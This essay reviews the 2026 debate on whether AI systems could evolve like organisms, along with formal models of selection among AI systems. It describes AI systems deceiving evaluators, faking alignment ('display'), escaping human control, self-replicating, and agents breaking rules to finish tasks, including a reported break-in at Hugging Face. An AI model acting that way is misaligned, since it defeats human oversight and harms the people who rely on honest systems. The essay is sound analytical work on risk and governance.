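AI companies want profits as well as docile systems. Boudry and Friederich argue that the profit motive need not make AI products dangerous, and point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Passengers avoid airlines that seem unsafe, regulators insist on standards, and courts can make negligence expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich also cite nuclear power, which is now one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, although some early critics expected competition to erode its safety.

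Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than reactors. A reactor can fail in a limited number of ways that engineers understand, whereas a general AI system could help a terrorist, mislead voters or seize computing power. AI models are also harder to understand. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes. The breeders' methods sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous, but they didn't produce selfishness.

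The history of aviation shows that competition can improve safety, but a plane crash is conspicuous and kills the airline's own customers. An AI agent that cheats on its owner's behalf mostly harms other people, who may never find out. In this respect, coal is a more worrying precedent. Power companies burned it for generations while the smoke harmed customers and non-customers alike, and it took laws to clean up the pollution.

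### The dispute of 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a fuller case for worry in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026. They consider AI systems whose components, ways of learning or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criterion and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. In ecosystem scenarios, they argue, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

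The danger doesn't depend on AI becoming more intelligent than people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals although it has no intelligence.

Müller and his co-authors say that current research is moving towards natural selection of the dangerous kind, whereas Hendrycks says that market competition already amounts to it. They also deny that domestication is reassuring. Boudry responded in an essay, a version of which appeared in Quillette in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). In July the journal printed a shorter version of his response with a reply by Müller and his co-authors, which Boudry then answered on his own website.

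### Many breeders

Müller and his co-authors object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. They think the process looks more like ecology than animal husbandry, because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions of a model spread. Anyone can download a model whose parameters are public, alter it and pass it on. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal for whatever gets past security filters.

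Boudry replies that domestication was never centralised. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops and dogs through separate decisions, many of them unconscious. He thinks having many different breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish, just as dogs have diverged into many breeds. He accepts that bad people may breed bad AI, but compares this to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. In both cases, the harm comes from what people want and doesn't require blind evolution.

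Boudry is right that having many selectors is not the same as having none. But variety is less reassuring if a single release could do lasting damage, because it would then matter little that other groups had bred harmless agents. Suppose 1,000 groups work on AI agents, and each independently has a 0.1% chance per year of releasing one that can copy itself and survive without help. The chance that at least one group does so within a year is 63%.

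### Breeding for intelligence

The deepest disagreement is over which trait developers select for. According to Müller and his co-authors, farmers have mostly selected animals for traits like fur colour or the taste of their milk, which don't affect whether people can control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people can control animals largely because people have more of it. Selecting for intelligence would therefore remove the advantage that makes control possible.

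Boudry answers that a more capable system need not be more ambitious. Programmers have been improving chess computers for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster without having become harder to control. In his view, a desire for dominance has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. He dismisses instrumental convergence, which would be another source, as weak and speculative.

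The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Müller and his co-authors are mainly worried about whether AI systems could escape control and Boudry about whether they would want to. A chess computer is also an easy case because it can only choose moves. A company that sells an AI agent wants it to write programs, use the internet and overcome obstacles without asking for help, and an agent would need the same abilities to escape.

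The foxes and dogs count against part of the objection from Müller and his co-authors, because breeders selected them for docility itself. AI developers can also select for docility, and usually try to. But nobody has bred an animal for docility while also making it more intelligent than its breeder. If docility and intelligence conflict, customers may pay more for intelligence.

### Judging by outward behaviour

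In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by how they behave. Tests of behaviour are bad at revealing rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically once in every million tasks, a developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If customers then give the model ten million tasks a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

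Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says that it was equally true of all domestication until recently. Breeders chose dogs by how they looked and behaved, without knowing how their genes worked. The comparison is fair, except that a dog that suddenly turns vicious can attack only the people near it, while the same flaw in a popular AI model would be in every copy.

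Tests of outward behavior can also select for the wrong trait. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts how Charles Ofria, one of the creators of the digital evolution system Avida, discovered this by accident. He wanted to prevent his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

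This worked for a while, but then reproduction began to speed up again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, whereas inputs in the main environment varied. The organisms had evolved to respond to the test inputs by not reproducing, so they passed the test and then reproduced quickly once they were back in the main population.

Ofria made the test inputs random, like those in the main environment, but some organisms still got through. These organisms only sometimes performed the calculations that sped up their reproduction. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of seeming slow in the test, and could benefit from the extra speed later. Ofria solved the problem by following each line of descent in the main environment and removing any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

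The organisms had no intentions and did not understand the test. Ofria controlled the criterion and could delete any organism, but he was selecting for slowness during the test, which turned out to be different from slowness in general. Organisms that happened to behave differently during the test left more descendants, and this was enough to produce deceptive behavior. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's claim that deception requires prior selfishness.

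Avida's organisms, however, reproduced by themselves over a great many generations. AI developers make far fewer versions of their models, and they can study a model's internal workings, run the same copy under thousands of conditions, and change the tests before each new version. These advantages will help only if developers use them and their tests are hard to tell apart from real use.

### Breeding or going feral?

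Boudry and his critics also disagree about how close AI is to going feral. The main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system that evolves programs for writing software. It picks a program from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version, which may then join the archive and become a parent in turn. Müller and his co-authors describe the system as edging closer to an ecosystem, since its search is open-ended and its programs get better at improving themselves.

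Boudry thinks this is plainly selective breeding. The programs reproduce according to how well they do on two sets of programming problems chosen by people, one of which involves fixing software bugs. None of the programs copies itself in the wild, and all are still selected by the criterion people imposed.

By the definitions both sides use, Boudry is right. If the researchers turned off their computers, evolution would stop. But they chose only the test and left the system to find its own ways of passing it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore a good example of breeding in which the breeder doesn't know what else may be changing. It would become an ecosystem if the programs could obtain their own computers and keep reproducing when people no longer wanted them to.

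Müller and his co-authors replied that AI systems have already copied themselves. Their original paper had also asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", after the Chinese city where doctors first identified Covid-19. Boudry objected that the coronavirus's ancestors had evolved in wild animals for an immense time, whereas people have always controlled AI. They answered that he had misunderstood them. They meant that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases reach humans, and that stricter rules could have limited those routes.

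Boudry notes that before 2020 many epidemiologists thought influenza the most likely cause of the next pandemic, and he expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems will cause trouble. This seems a reason for more caution, because rules against particular dangerous systems would miss the ones nobody predicted. A general rule against releasing AI systems that copy themselves would not require such a prediction.

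His point about the virus's long evolution is also weaker than it looks. A virus had to evolve every ability it has, but an AI system that went feral would start with the skills its developers gave it, perhaps including the ability to find flaws in other software.

An AI that went feral would start with its domesticated habits. One reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that wolves are wild, not feral, and that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely than wolves to be friendly to people. An AI bred for docility might also stay fairly docile for some time. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants return to the wild, notes that domestication can make organisms worse at surviving there, but that many survive anyway. How long an AI's good habits lasted would depend on how fast it changed and on whether those habits stopped it from spreading.

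### What both sides accept

Both sides agree that meeting Lewontin's conditions doesn't by itself make AI systems selfish, and that blind selection among AI systems reproducing in the wild would be dangerous. Boudry doesn't expect feral AI to end the world, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks somebody will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose.

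They disagree about how much people should give up to prevent it. Müller and his co-authors invoke the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and his co-authors want governments to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that people who apply the principle tend to ignore the harm of doing without a technology. He blames the principle for the opposition to nuclear power. He says this opposition led people to burn fossil fuels instead, and that the air pollution caused tens of thousands of early deaths. He accepts, though, that a special rule may make sense for catastrophes that can't be undone.

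A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would do little harm, so the two sides could support it without agreeing on how likely AI is to go feral. But the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". Taken literally, this would rule out publishing a model's parameters, since anyone can copy them afterwards. Many researchers and small companies rely on models with published parameters, so the case for this stricter control depends heavily on how likely AI is to go feral.

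### When should regulators step in?

If the danger begins when people lose control of reproduction, regulators need a way to tell when that is about to happen. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeding and ecosystems is useful but hard to enforce without measurable thresholds. Existing rules mostly concern a model's capabilities and intended use. Rana and Singh would also ask whether the model and the software around it could together become a lineage.

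They propose that an assessment should cover at least five properties:

| Property | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|
| Replication | The system can start new copies of itself |
| Inheritance | Instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next |
| Variation | The system can rewrite, retrain or combine versions |
| Selection | Rewards, sales, users' attention or evasion of controls affect which versions last |
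| Access | The system can use the internet, rented computers, robots or an institution's procedures |

Some systems already have several of these properties. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an AI agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory while it runs. That provides variation and inheritance, but the agent isn't feral if people still decide where it runs and when it stops.

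Rana and Singh would forbid powerful agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would need a revocable digital signature, and developers would have to run shutdown tests they had specified in advance. These rules are sensible, but most are prohibitions rather than measurements. Rana and Singh don't say how much inheritance or variation is too much, or how an assessor should combine the five properties into a decision.

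Their most useful suggestion may be that developers keep lineage records, showing which instructions, memories, tools and model parts each version took from earlier ones. An investigator who found a hidden flaw in one agent could then use the records to look for it in the agent's relatives. Ofria also followed lines of descent to solve his problem in Avida, but he could see every organism in the population. Lineage records would be much less complete for models that anyone can download and alter in private.

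## Mathematical models of selection among AI systems

Boudry and his critics argue mostly from what happened to animals. In 2026 researchers published two mathematical models that start from stated assumptions instead. One describes AI systems that design their own successors while people decide which of them get computing power. The other describes AI systems that rely on people to get them running again after a breakdown. Both assume that AI systems are under selection, and the researchers used them to study what that selection would favour.

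### A branching tree of designs

Kenneth Harris of University College London's Institute of Neurology models all possible AI programs as points on a tree that branches forever. Each program proposes successors, with probabilities that depend only on its own code. People can't change these probabilities, but they decide how much computing power to give a program's descendants, and the model defines that amount as the program's fitness. The model also assumes that a lineage never returns to an earlier design, which is a reasonable simplification because the number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

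Fitness covers only the next generation. A program may get plenty of computing power and still have few descendants in the long run, because it designs poor successors. Harris therefore defines a measure of long-run success called the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of program $n$ and let $Z_n(s)$ be the amount of its descendants $s$ generations later. The lineage exponent is

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

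A lineage's exponent is the factor by which it grows per generation, averaged over the long run. The average is a geometric mean because growth factors multiply from one generation to the next. Suppose one lineage's fitness alternates between 4 and 1, while another's is always 2.2. The alternating lineage has the higher ordinary average, 2.5, but it only quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2. The steady lineage grows by a factor of 4.84 in the same time and takes over.

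A program's exponent can't be lower than that of any of its descendants, since their success counts towards its own. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent drops below the original program's will shrink to a negligible share, however well it is doing now. The AI model with the most customers today might therefore leave almost no descendants, while an obscure one founds the lineage that lasts. The traits of currently successful systems are a poor guide to what selection will eventually favour.

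### Why fitness need not rise

The biologist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that selection raises average fitness if offspring are exact copies of their parents. But AI systems that redesign their successors don't make exact copies, and the redesign term in the Price equation can outweigh the selection term. In Harris's extreme case, each program designs only one kind of successor. If every successor is half as fit as its parent, fitness falls towards zero because there is nothing better to select.

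The fittest program may lose to a less fit one whose successors work more reliably. Suppose a brilliant AI gets enough computing power for ten successors, of which two work, while a mediocre AI gets enough for three, of which 90% work on average. The brilliant AI's lineage doubles each generation, while the mediocre one's grows by a factor of 2.7. Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments in which viruses evolved this way.

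He proves that average fitness will rise to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, $\eta$, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy produces only further copies, so it preserves the fitness its lineage has reached even if all the lineage's other successors fail. A weaker condition, that each program has a chance $\eta$ of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees much less. With $\eta=0.1$, the long-run average could be as low as a tenth of the best reachable fitness.

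The upper limit seems safe to assume, since nobody can multiply an AI's computing power a millionfold overnight. Locking is more doubtful. Developers keep old models and can go back to one if its replacement disappoints, but the theorem requires every program to put a fixed share of its offspring into locked copies in every generation, and companies usually retire old models. Oddly, locked copies also eventually make up nearly the whole population, so fitness reaches its maximum only as self-designing systems dwindle to a tiny share.

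High fitness is good for people only if they give computing power to systems that benefit them. Under locking, the average benefit to people approaches the benefit from the fittest programs, if this benefit is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness. If a single rare program could cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome might be terrible even if almost every program had maximum fitness.

### Selection for deception

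Suppose people give computing power to the AI systems that seem most capable, and a system's fitness is its real capability plus what it gains by deceiving its evaluators. A deceptive system that scores 7 for capability and 3 for deception has a fitness of 10, while an honest system that scores 8 for capability has a fitness of 8. The ratio of deceptive to honest systems grows by a factor of $10/8=1.25$ each generation. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, the deceptive systems outnumber the honest ones by about 9 to 1 after ten generations, although they are less capable.

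Harris proves a more general result. He assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so a system that scores 8 and 3 can also appear, and it beats both of the others. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, capability and deception each approach their highest reachable contribution to fitness. People end up with systems that are as capable as possible and that also deceive them to whatever extent most increases fitness. If deception could improve only at the expense of capability, selection would maximise the total instead, and people might get systems that are less capable as well as deceptive.

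However, deception never lowers fitness in this model, and whether that holds depends on how good the evaluators are. Suppose they catch the system that scores 7 and 3 with probability $q$, and give it nothing when they do. Its average fitness is then $10(1-q)$. If $q$ is above 20%, this is lower than the honest system's 8, and selection would favour honesty.

The theorem also concerns the distant future. With a 25% advantage, deceptive systems that start as 1% of the population become the majority in 21 generations. With a 2% advantage they need more than 230, which would take over a century at two generations a year. But AI systems that design their own successors might have much shorter generations.

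Harris tentatively suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks rather than by human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling human judges. He accepts that systems could still exploit flaws in the tests, as Ofria's digital organisms did. People also want things that are hard to score automatically, such as honest advice about whether to have an operation.

Harris leaves out communication between AI systems, borrowing between lineages, and designs that respond to what people do, and these omissions could matter a great deal. If lineages borrow code, for example, a trick for deceiving evaluators could spread without its original lineage becoming dominant. An AI that understood what evaluators reward could also design its successors to have those traits, instead of relying on selection to produce them.

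### Alignment as insurance

In Harris's model, people allocate computing power by a fixed rule. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, let the human and AI populations affect each other. An AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model, and a generation is a training and deployment cycle lasting three months to a year. An aligned instance spends some of its resources on a service to people, such as public health, while a self-directed instance spends all of its resources on copying itself. "Aligned" therefore refers only to an instance's behavior, whatever its goals.

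Lo and Zhao argue that selection can favour the service even though it reduces the number of copies a lineage makes. Instances of a lineage share parameters, data and hardware, so one fault can stop all of them at once. If people prefer to restore instances that have helped them, alignment works like insurance, in that a lineage makes fewer copies in normal generations but is more likely to be restored after a failure.

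Here is a simplified illustration with invented numbers. Four generations in five are normal, and a shared failure strikes in the other one.

| Copies left by each instance | Normal generation (80%) | After a shared failure (20%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aligned | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Self-directed | 2 | 0.1 |

A self-directed instance leaves more copies on average, 1.62 against 1.38. But over four normal generations and one failure, a wholly self-directed lineage grows by a factor of only $2^4\times0.1=1.6$, because the failure destroys most of what it has gained. A wholly aligned lineage grows by a factor of $1.5^4\times0.9$, or about 4.6. If a share $f$ of a lineage's instances is aligned, its long-run growth rate is

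$$G(f)=0.8\ln(2-0.5f)+0.2\ln(0.1+0.8f)$$

This is highest when $f=0.7$. The lineage then grows by a factor of about 4.9 over the same five generations, so a little self-direction increases growth, but only slightly.

If people target their help badly, aligned instances might leave 0.5 copies after a failure and self-directed ones 0.4. The self-directed lineage then grows by a factor of 6.4 over five generations and the aligned one by about 2.5. The best share of aligned instances is zero, because self-directed instances get nearly as much help after a failure and leave more copies in the other generations.

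Lo and Zhao's general formula for the best share, when people help only after failures, is

$$f^*=\frac{p}{c}-\frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1}-\frac{1-p}{2s-1}\cdot\frac{h_A}{h_H}$$

with anything below zero counting as zero and anything above one as one. Here $p$ is the probability of a shared failure and $c$ is the fraction of normal copies that an aligned instance gives up. People restore an aligned instance with probability $s$, which must be more than one half, and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$. Human help provides $h_H$ copies per restored instance, and the AI systems can provide $h_A$ copies per instance by themselves. The well-targeted case above has $p=0.2$, $c=0.25$, $s=0.9$ and $h_A=0$, which gives $0.8-0.1=0.7$.

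In this model, machines' dependence on people, which Samuel Butler relied on, is not enough to make them kind. If people restore aligned and self-directed instances alike, selection does not favour alignment, however much AI systems need the help. Aligned systems might make humanity richer and better able to support AI, but their self-directed competitors would share that benefit.

The assumption that alignment costs copies in normal times deserves some suspicion. At present, AI models get copied largely because customers find them useful. The full model allows for this by letting people reward instances in normal generations, and selection favours complete alignment once

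$$(2s-1)B\ge c$$

where $B$ is the reward as a fraction of a self-directed instance's normal output. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. In the illustration, a reward of about 31% would be enough, and the insurance would no longer matter. But customers pay for what benefits them, and they may pay little for a service that benefits everyone.

Lo and Zhao also assume that instances of a lineage act independently, so that 70% can behave one way and 30% the other. Copies with identical parameters may instead all behave the same way. An appendix to the paper shows that selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the illustration, it would favour full alignment only while AI systems' own ability to recover stayed below about 27% of what people could provide, compared with a limit of 70% for independent instances.

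The idea that people would restore instances one at a time is also a little strange. A company whose model had a faulty parameter file would probably repair the file and restart everything, including the self-directed instances. The mathematics still holds if people favour whole lineages in proportion to how much of their behaviour was aligned, but it would fail if people restored whatever was most profitable.

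### When the insurance stops paying

Selection favours some alignment only if human help is accurate enough and AI systems need it enough. Suppose that a shared failure happens in 2% of generations and that aligned systems make 10% fewer copies in normal generations. By Lo and Zhao's formula, people must then target help with more than about 85.5% accuracy, even if AI systems can't recover alone. An institution that judges 90% of instances correctly, and follows its own judgement 90% of the time, would fall short, with an accuracy of only $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$. Under the same assumptions, selection favours no alignment, even with perfect targeting, once AI systems' own capacity to recover reaches about 20% of what people provide.

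AI systems might acquire that capacity by devoting resources to it. In the illustration, an aligned instance gives up a quarter of its normal copies and gains 0.8 copies after a failure. If giving up the same quarter for backup computers would gain more than 0.8 copies, selection would favour backups and no alignment at all. The switch is sudden because aligned behaviour and backups provide the same protection, and selection favours whichever provides more of it for the copies given up.

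AI systems could also become less dependent on people by growing more numerous, even without better technology. If people can restore only a fixed total number of copies, each instance gets less help as the AI population grows. Suppose the earlier illustration is changed so that AI systems provide a tenth as much restoration for themselves as people provide. The best share of alignment is then 60%. If the AI population doubles, human help per instance halves and the share drops to 50%. At seven times the original population, the share is zero. With these numbers, the AI population can keep growing without human help, so the alignment eventually disappears for good.

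People may also stop targeting their help, because checking how AI systems behave takes effort and everyone may benefit from the result. Lo and Zhao suppose that some people target their help, others help indiscriminately, and children inherit the tendency. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, the people who check leave fewer descendants, so checking dies out and so does alignment. If the checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only when enough people already do it, because a few checkers can't change what AI systems gain from alignment.

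Human evolution is much too slow for this to be a serious forecast. But the same free-rider problem could arise among companies within a few years, since each could save money by leaving the audits to its rivals. Governments can remedy this by paying inspectors out of taxes, as they already do for food. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real human responses depend on institutions their model leaves out.

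### Strong penalties and evasion

Besides withholding help, people can limit the copying of AI systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that removes a fraction of a system's copies, and compare four types of system. Self-directed systems accept the penalty. Compliant systems help people. Display systems remain self-directed but spend resources to look aligned. Escape systems spend resources to copy themselves where people have no control.

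In their example, compliance reduces the number of copies a system leaves by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. The table shows how many copies each type leaves, as a fraction of the number a self-directed system would leave without any penalty.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
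| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

The 10% penalty is too weak to make self-direction a losing strategy. The 90% penalty is so strong that compliant systems do badly when evaluators misjudge them, and display does better because evaluators never catch it. Compliance is the most successful strategy only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

That upper limit depends on the evaluators' error rate. If they misjudged one system in twenty instead of one in ten, the formula would give no upper limit, so even a 100% penalty would favour compliance. Raising the cost of display from 15% to 20% would also remove the limit. The example therefore supports accurate evaluation more than leniency.

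Control may also weaken by itself. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao assume that people can punish AI systems only to the extent that they can manage without them. Suppose that staying independent of AI reduces people's own reproduction by 30%, and that in one human generation in ten, AI fails and only independent people reproduce. Selection then favours independence in a third of the population. If the largest possible penalty is 50%, people can impose only about 17%, which is too little to favour compliance if complying puts an AI system at a 20% disadvantage. People keep less independence as AI becomes more reliable. The assumption about who reproduces is far-fetched, but companies deciding whether to keep training staff to work without AI would face a similar choice.

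If control ends, selection acts on whatever people still reward. When alignment reduces a system's fitness by 5% per AI generation and brings no compensating benefit, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems falls to less than 8% of its starting value in 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation. The decline can be much slower if people still give aligned systems some targeted help. In three simulated cases, the long-run share of aligned systems was 48%, 38% and 20%, but their share still averaged at least 87% over the first human generation after control ended. People in those populations would have seen mostly well-behaved AI for decades and could easily have concluded that the alignment problem was solved.

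### Whether people survive

An AI population that is partly aligned may still do people more harm than good. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned activity makes the human population grow faster, self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly, and both effects strengthen as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If those effects have no upper limit, people need an aligned share of more than

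$$f_{\text{req}}=\frac{\beta_-}{\beta_++\beta_-}$$

where $\beta_+$ is the benefit of a unit of aligned activity and $\beta_-$ is the harm of a unit of self-directed activity. If the two are equal, more than half of AI activity has to be aligned. If the harm is twice the benefit, more than two thirds has to be. The 60% that selection favours when AI systems can provide a tenth as much restoration as people would suffice in the first case but not in the second, where the number of people would eventually fall towards zero.

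AI systems that can't recover from failures at all without people are less dangerous. As people become scarcer, the systems get less help recovering, so the next shared failure shrinks the AI population. Human numbers then have a chance to rebound, much as hares do when lynxes starve. Because this protection comes from the AI systems' dependence on people, it doesn't require them to be well behaved.

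When AI systems can recover on their own and human help grows with the human population, chance can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, and in 52% of them alignment rose high enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing. In one example run, people flourished after five shared failures in the first human generation, while in another they declined after only one. The additional failures slowed the growth of AI, which gave the human population time to grow large enough for alignment to be advantageous.

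Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters, assuming that AI systems couldn't recover alone and that people gave no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured enough alignment in only 2.4% of them. With a normal-time reward of 20%, the figure was 36.4%. They warn against reading these as probabilities, since they chose the ranges for illustration. The comparison still shows how much the pessimistic result depends on assuming that people don't reward good behaviour until something breaks.

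The model also tracks only the number of people, so a future in which the human population grew steadily but had no say in anything important would count as coexistence.

### Learning from what people reward

Two companion papers examine how AI systems might acquire the behaviour that selection favours. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) consider an agent choosing between completing a task and obeying a rule, such as an assistant deciding whether to send a sensitive document or withhold it. Suppose that people reward sending it in 80% of generations and withholding it in the other 20%, and that copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. A lineage that always sends the document dies out the first time people reward withholding it. The lineage that grows fastest sends it 80% of the time, even though each copy is then right only 68% of the time, compared with 80%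 if it always sent the document.

This result again depends on copies sharing the same luck. If each copy's customer judged it separately, a lineage would do best by always sending the document. But selection can produce an absolute prohibition if people never reward breaking a rule in some situation, because the fastest-growing lineage then never breaks it there.

A test that rewards only finished tasks favours agents that always finish, even if they have to break rules to do so. Brennan and colleagues apply this reasoning to the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in 2026, though they acknowledge that the incident doesn't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

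Brennan and colleagues recommend letting an agent learn from people's rewards. In their model, such an agent counts how often people have rewarded each choice and acts in the same proportions, but its good habits can still wear off. If people favoured following a rule in 900 of the 1,000 cases it learned from, the agent would break the rule a tenth of the time. After 200 further rewards for finishing the task by breaking the rule, it would break it a quarter of the time, and after about 800 it would start to break it more often than not. Agents that forget old cases change faster. Their experiments used small neural networks, and they don't claim that language models learn in the same way. They also point out that an agent trained like this learns what people reward, which may not be what people ought to value.

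The other companion paper, Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares the speed of selection among fixed behaviours, inherited learning, and inherited learning by agents that also generate variants of themselves and keep the best. Selection among fixed behaviours can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at first, and without mutation it can't succeed if no agent has that behaviour. Inherited learning removes this wait. If each generation closes a fifth of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, about 11% of the gap remains after ten generations. If agents also generate variants, and the best variant closes half of the gap before learning closes a fifth of the rest, only about 0.01% remains.

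This assumes that whoever judges the variants has the right target. If the target is wrong, agents that search more reach the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes might correct them, but perhaps slowly. The result makes Harris's suggestion of automated tests look riskier, because agents that search quickly would also find a test's flaws quickly.

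### Estimating the parameters

Some of the quantities in Harris's model could be measured now. Researchers who run AI systems that rewrite their own code can estimate $\eta$ for the weaker condition by counting how often a new version does at least as well as its parent. Fitness could be measured from company records of how much computing power each model's successors received. To measure how deception affects the computing power a model receives, researchers could train pairs of models with the same real ability, make one of each pair exaggerate its results, and compare how much evaluators would give them. Repeating this with models of different ability would test whether capability and deception are independent. They probably aren't, since a more capable model should be better at deceiving.

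Lo and Zhao's parameters are harder to estimate because, they say, there is no suitable record of failures that would eliminate every instance that isn't restored. Someone could start such a record by logging faults, security recalls and withdrawals that affect a whole family of models. But these failures should be rare, and fifty generations without one would be statistically compatible with any failure probability up to about 6%. That includes the entire range Lo and Zhao use in their main calculation, 0.1% to 5%.

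Targeting accuracy is easier to study. An auditor could assess how a sample of AI agents had behaved, then check which ones their owners repaired, expanded or shut down. Researchers could estimate the cost of alignment, and the reward for it, by comparing the earnings of agents that differ only in whether they refuse profitable but harmful jobs. Controlled tests could measure how well an AI agent restores itself on spare machines without help.

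The effects of AI on human population growth would be the hardest to estimate, because birth and death rates also respond to housing, medicine, war and many other things, and AI has been widespread for only a few years. Until someone can separate its effect from the rest, nobody can say whether people need 10% of AI behaviour to be aligned or 90%, the range Lo and Zhao had to assume.

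## Whether an AI that never evolved would lack hostile drives

Harris, Lo and Zhao all assume that AI systems are under selection. Many people reject that assumption and take comfort in doing so, reasoning that if natural selection gave animals their urges to survive and dominate, a machine that people designed should have neither. Whether they are right depends on what else could make a machine resist its owners.

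### The case for reassurance

In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker argues that people who fear a robot takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and says it doesn't supply the goal. Human intelligence comes with a wish to dominate rivals and amass resources because humans evolved through a competitive process. A designed AI, he says, could just as easily think like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. He advises against building a malevolent, all-powerful, tamper-proof computer.

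Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in close groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than intelligence.

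In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Eric Drexler (2025) points out that an organism that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else about it. Developers select parameters, model architectures, training methods and data by how well the resulting system does its tasks, not by whether it survives. Drexler therefore expects AI systems to apply their intelligence when asked, without wanting anything for themselves. He worries more about systems that please people too well, as social media feeds do.

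In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen traces values to living things' need to constantly rebuild themselves. He argues that animals evolved internal substitutes for natural selection, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. A language model has no body to maintain. Heylighen says that if its electricity failed, it would stop and do nothing to get the power back. He adds that users select AI for usefulness, which makes it servile rather than selfish.

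Some of these arguments conflict. Pinker, LeCun, Zador and Drexler separate intelligence from goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does too, and calls the separation the orthogonality thesis, but he concludes that a brilliant AI might care nothing for people, since any goal can go with any level of intelligence. Heylighen rejects the thesis because language models learn knowledge and values together from human writing. A reader can't accept both Pinker's premise and Heylighen's, because if intelligence doesn't bring any particular values with it, it can't be relied on to bring good ones.

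### Other causes of the same behaviour

LeCun and Zador say that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. This is true of today's systems. But it doesn't follow that an AI wouldn't want to take over the world, as they also claim, because natural selection may not be the only source of such a wish. The lack of an evolutionary past makes hostile behaviour less likely, but how much less depends on the other causes.

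Pinker partly avoids the mistake. He says that no law forces intelligent agents to become conquerors, and the shmoos illustrate this well enough, but this shows only that an AI could be harmless, not that it will be.

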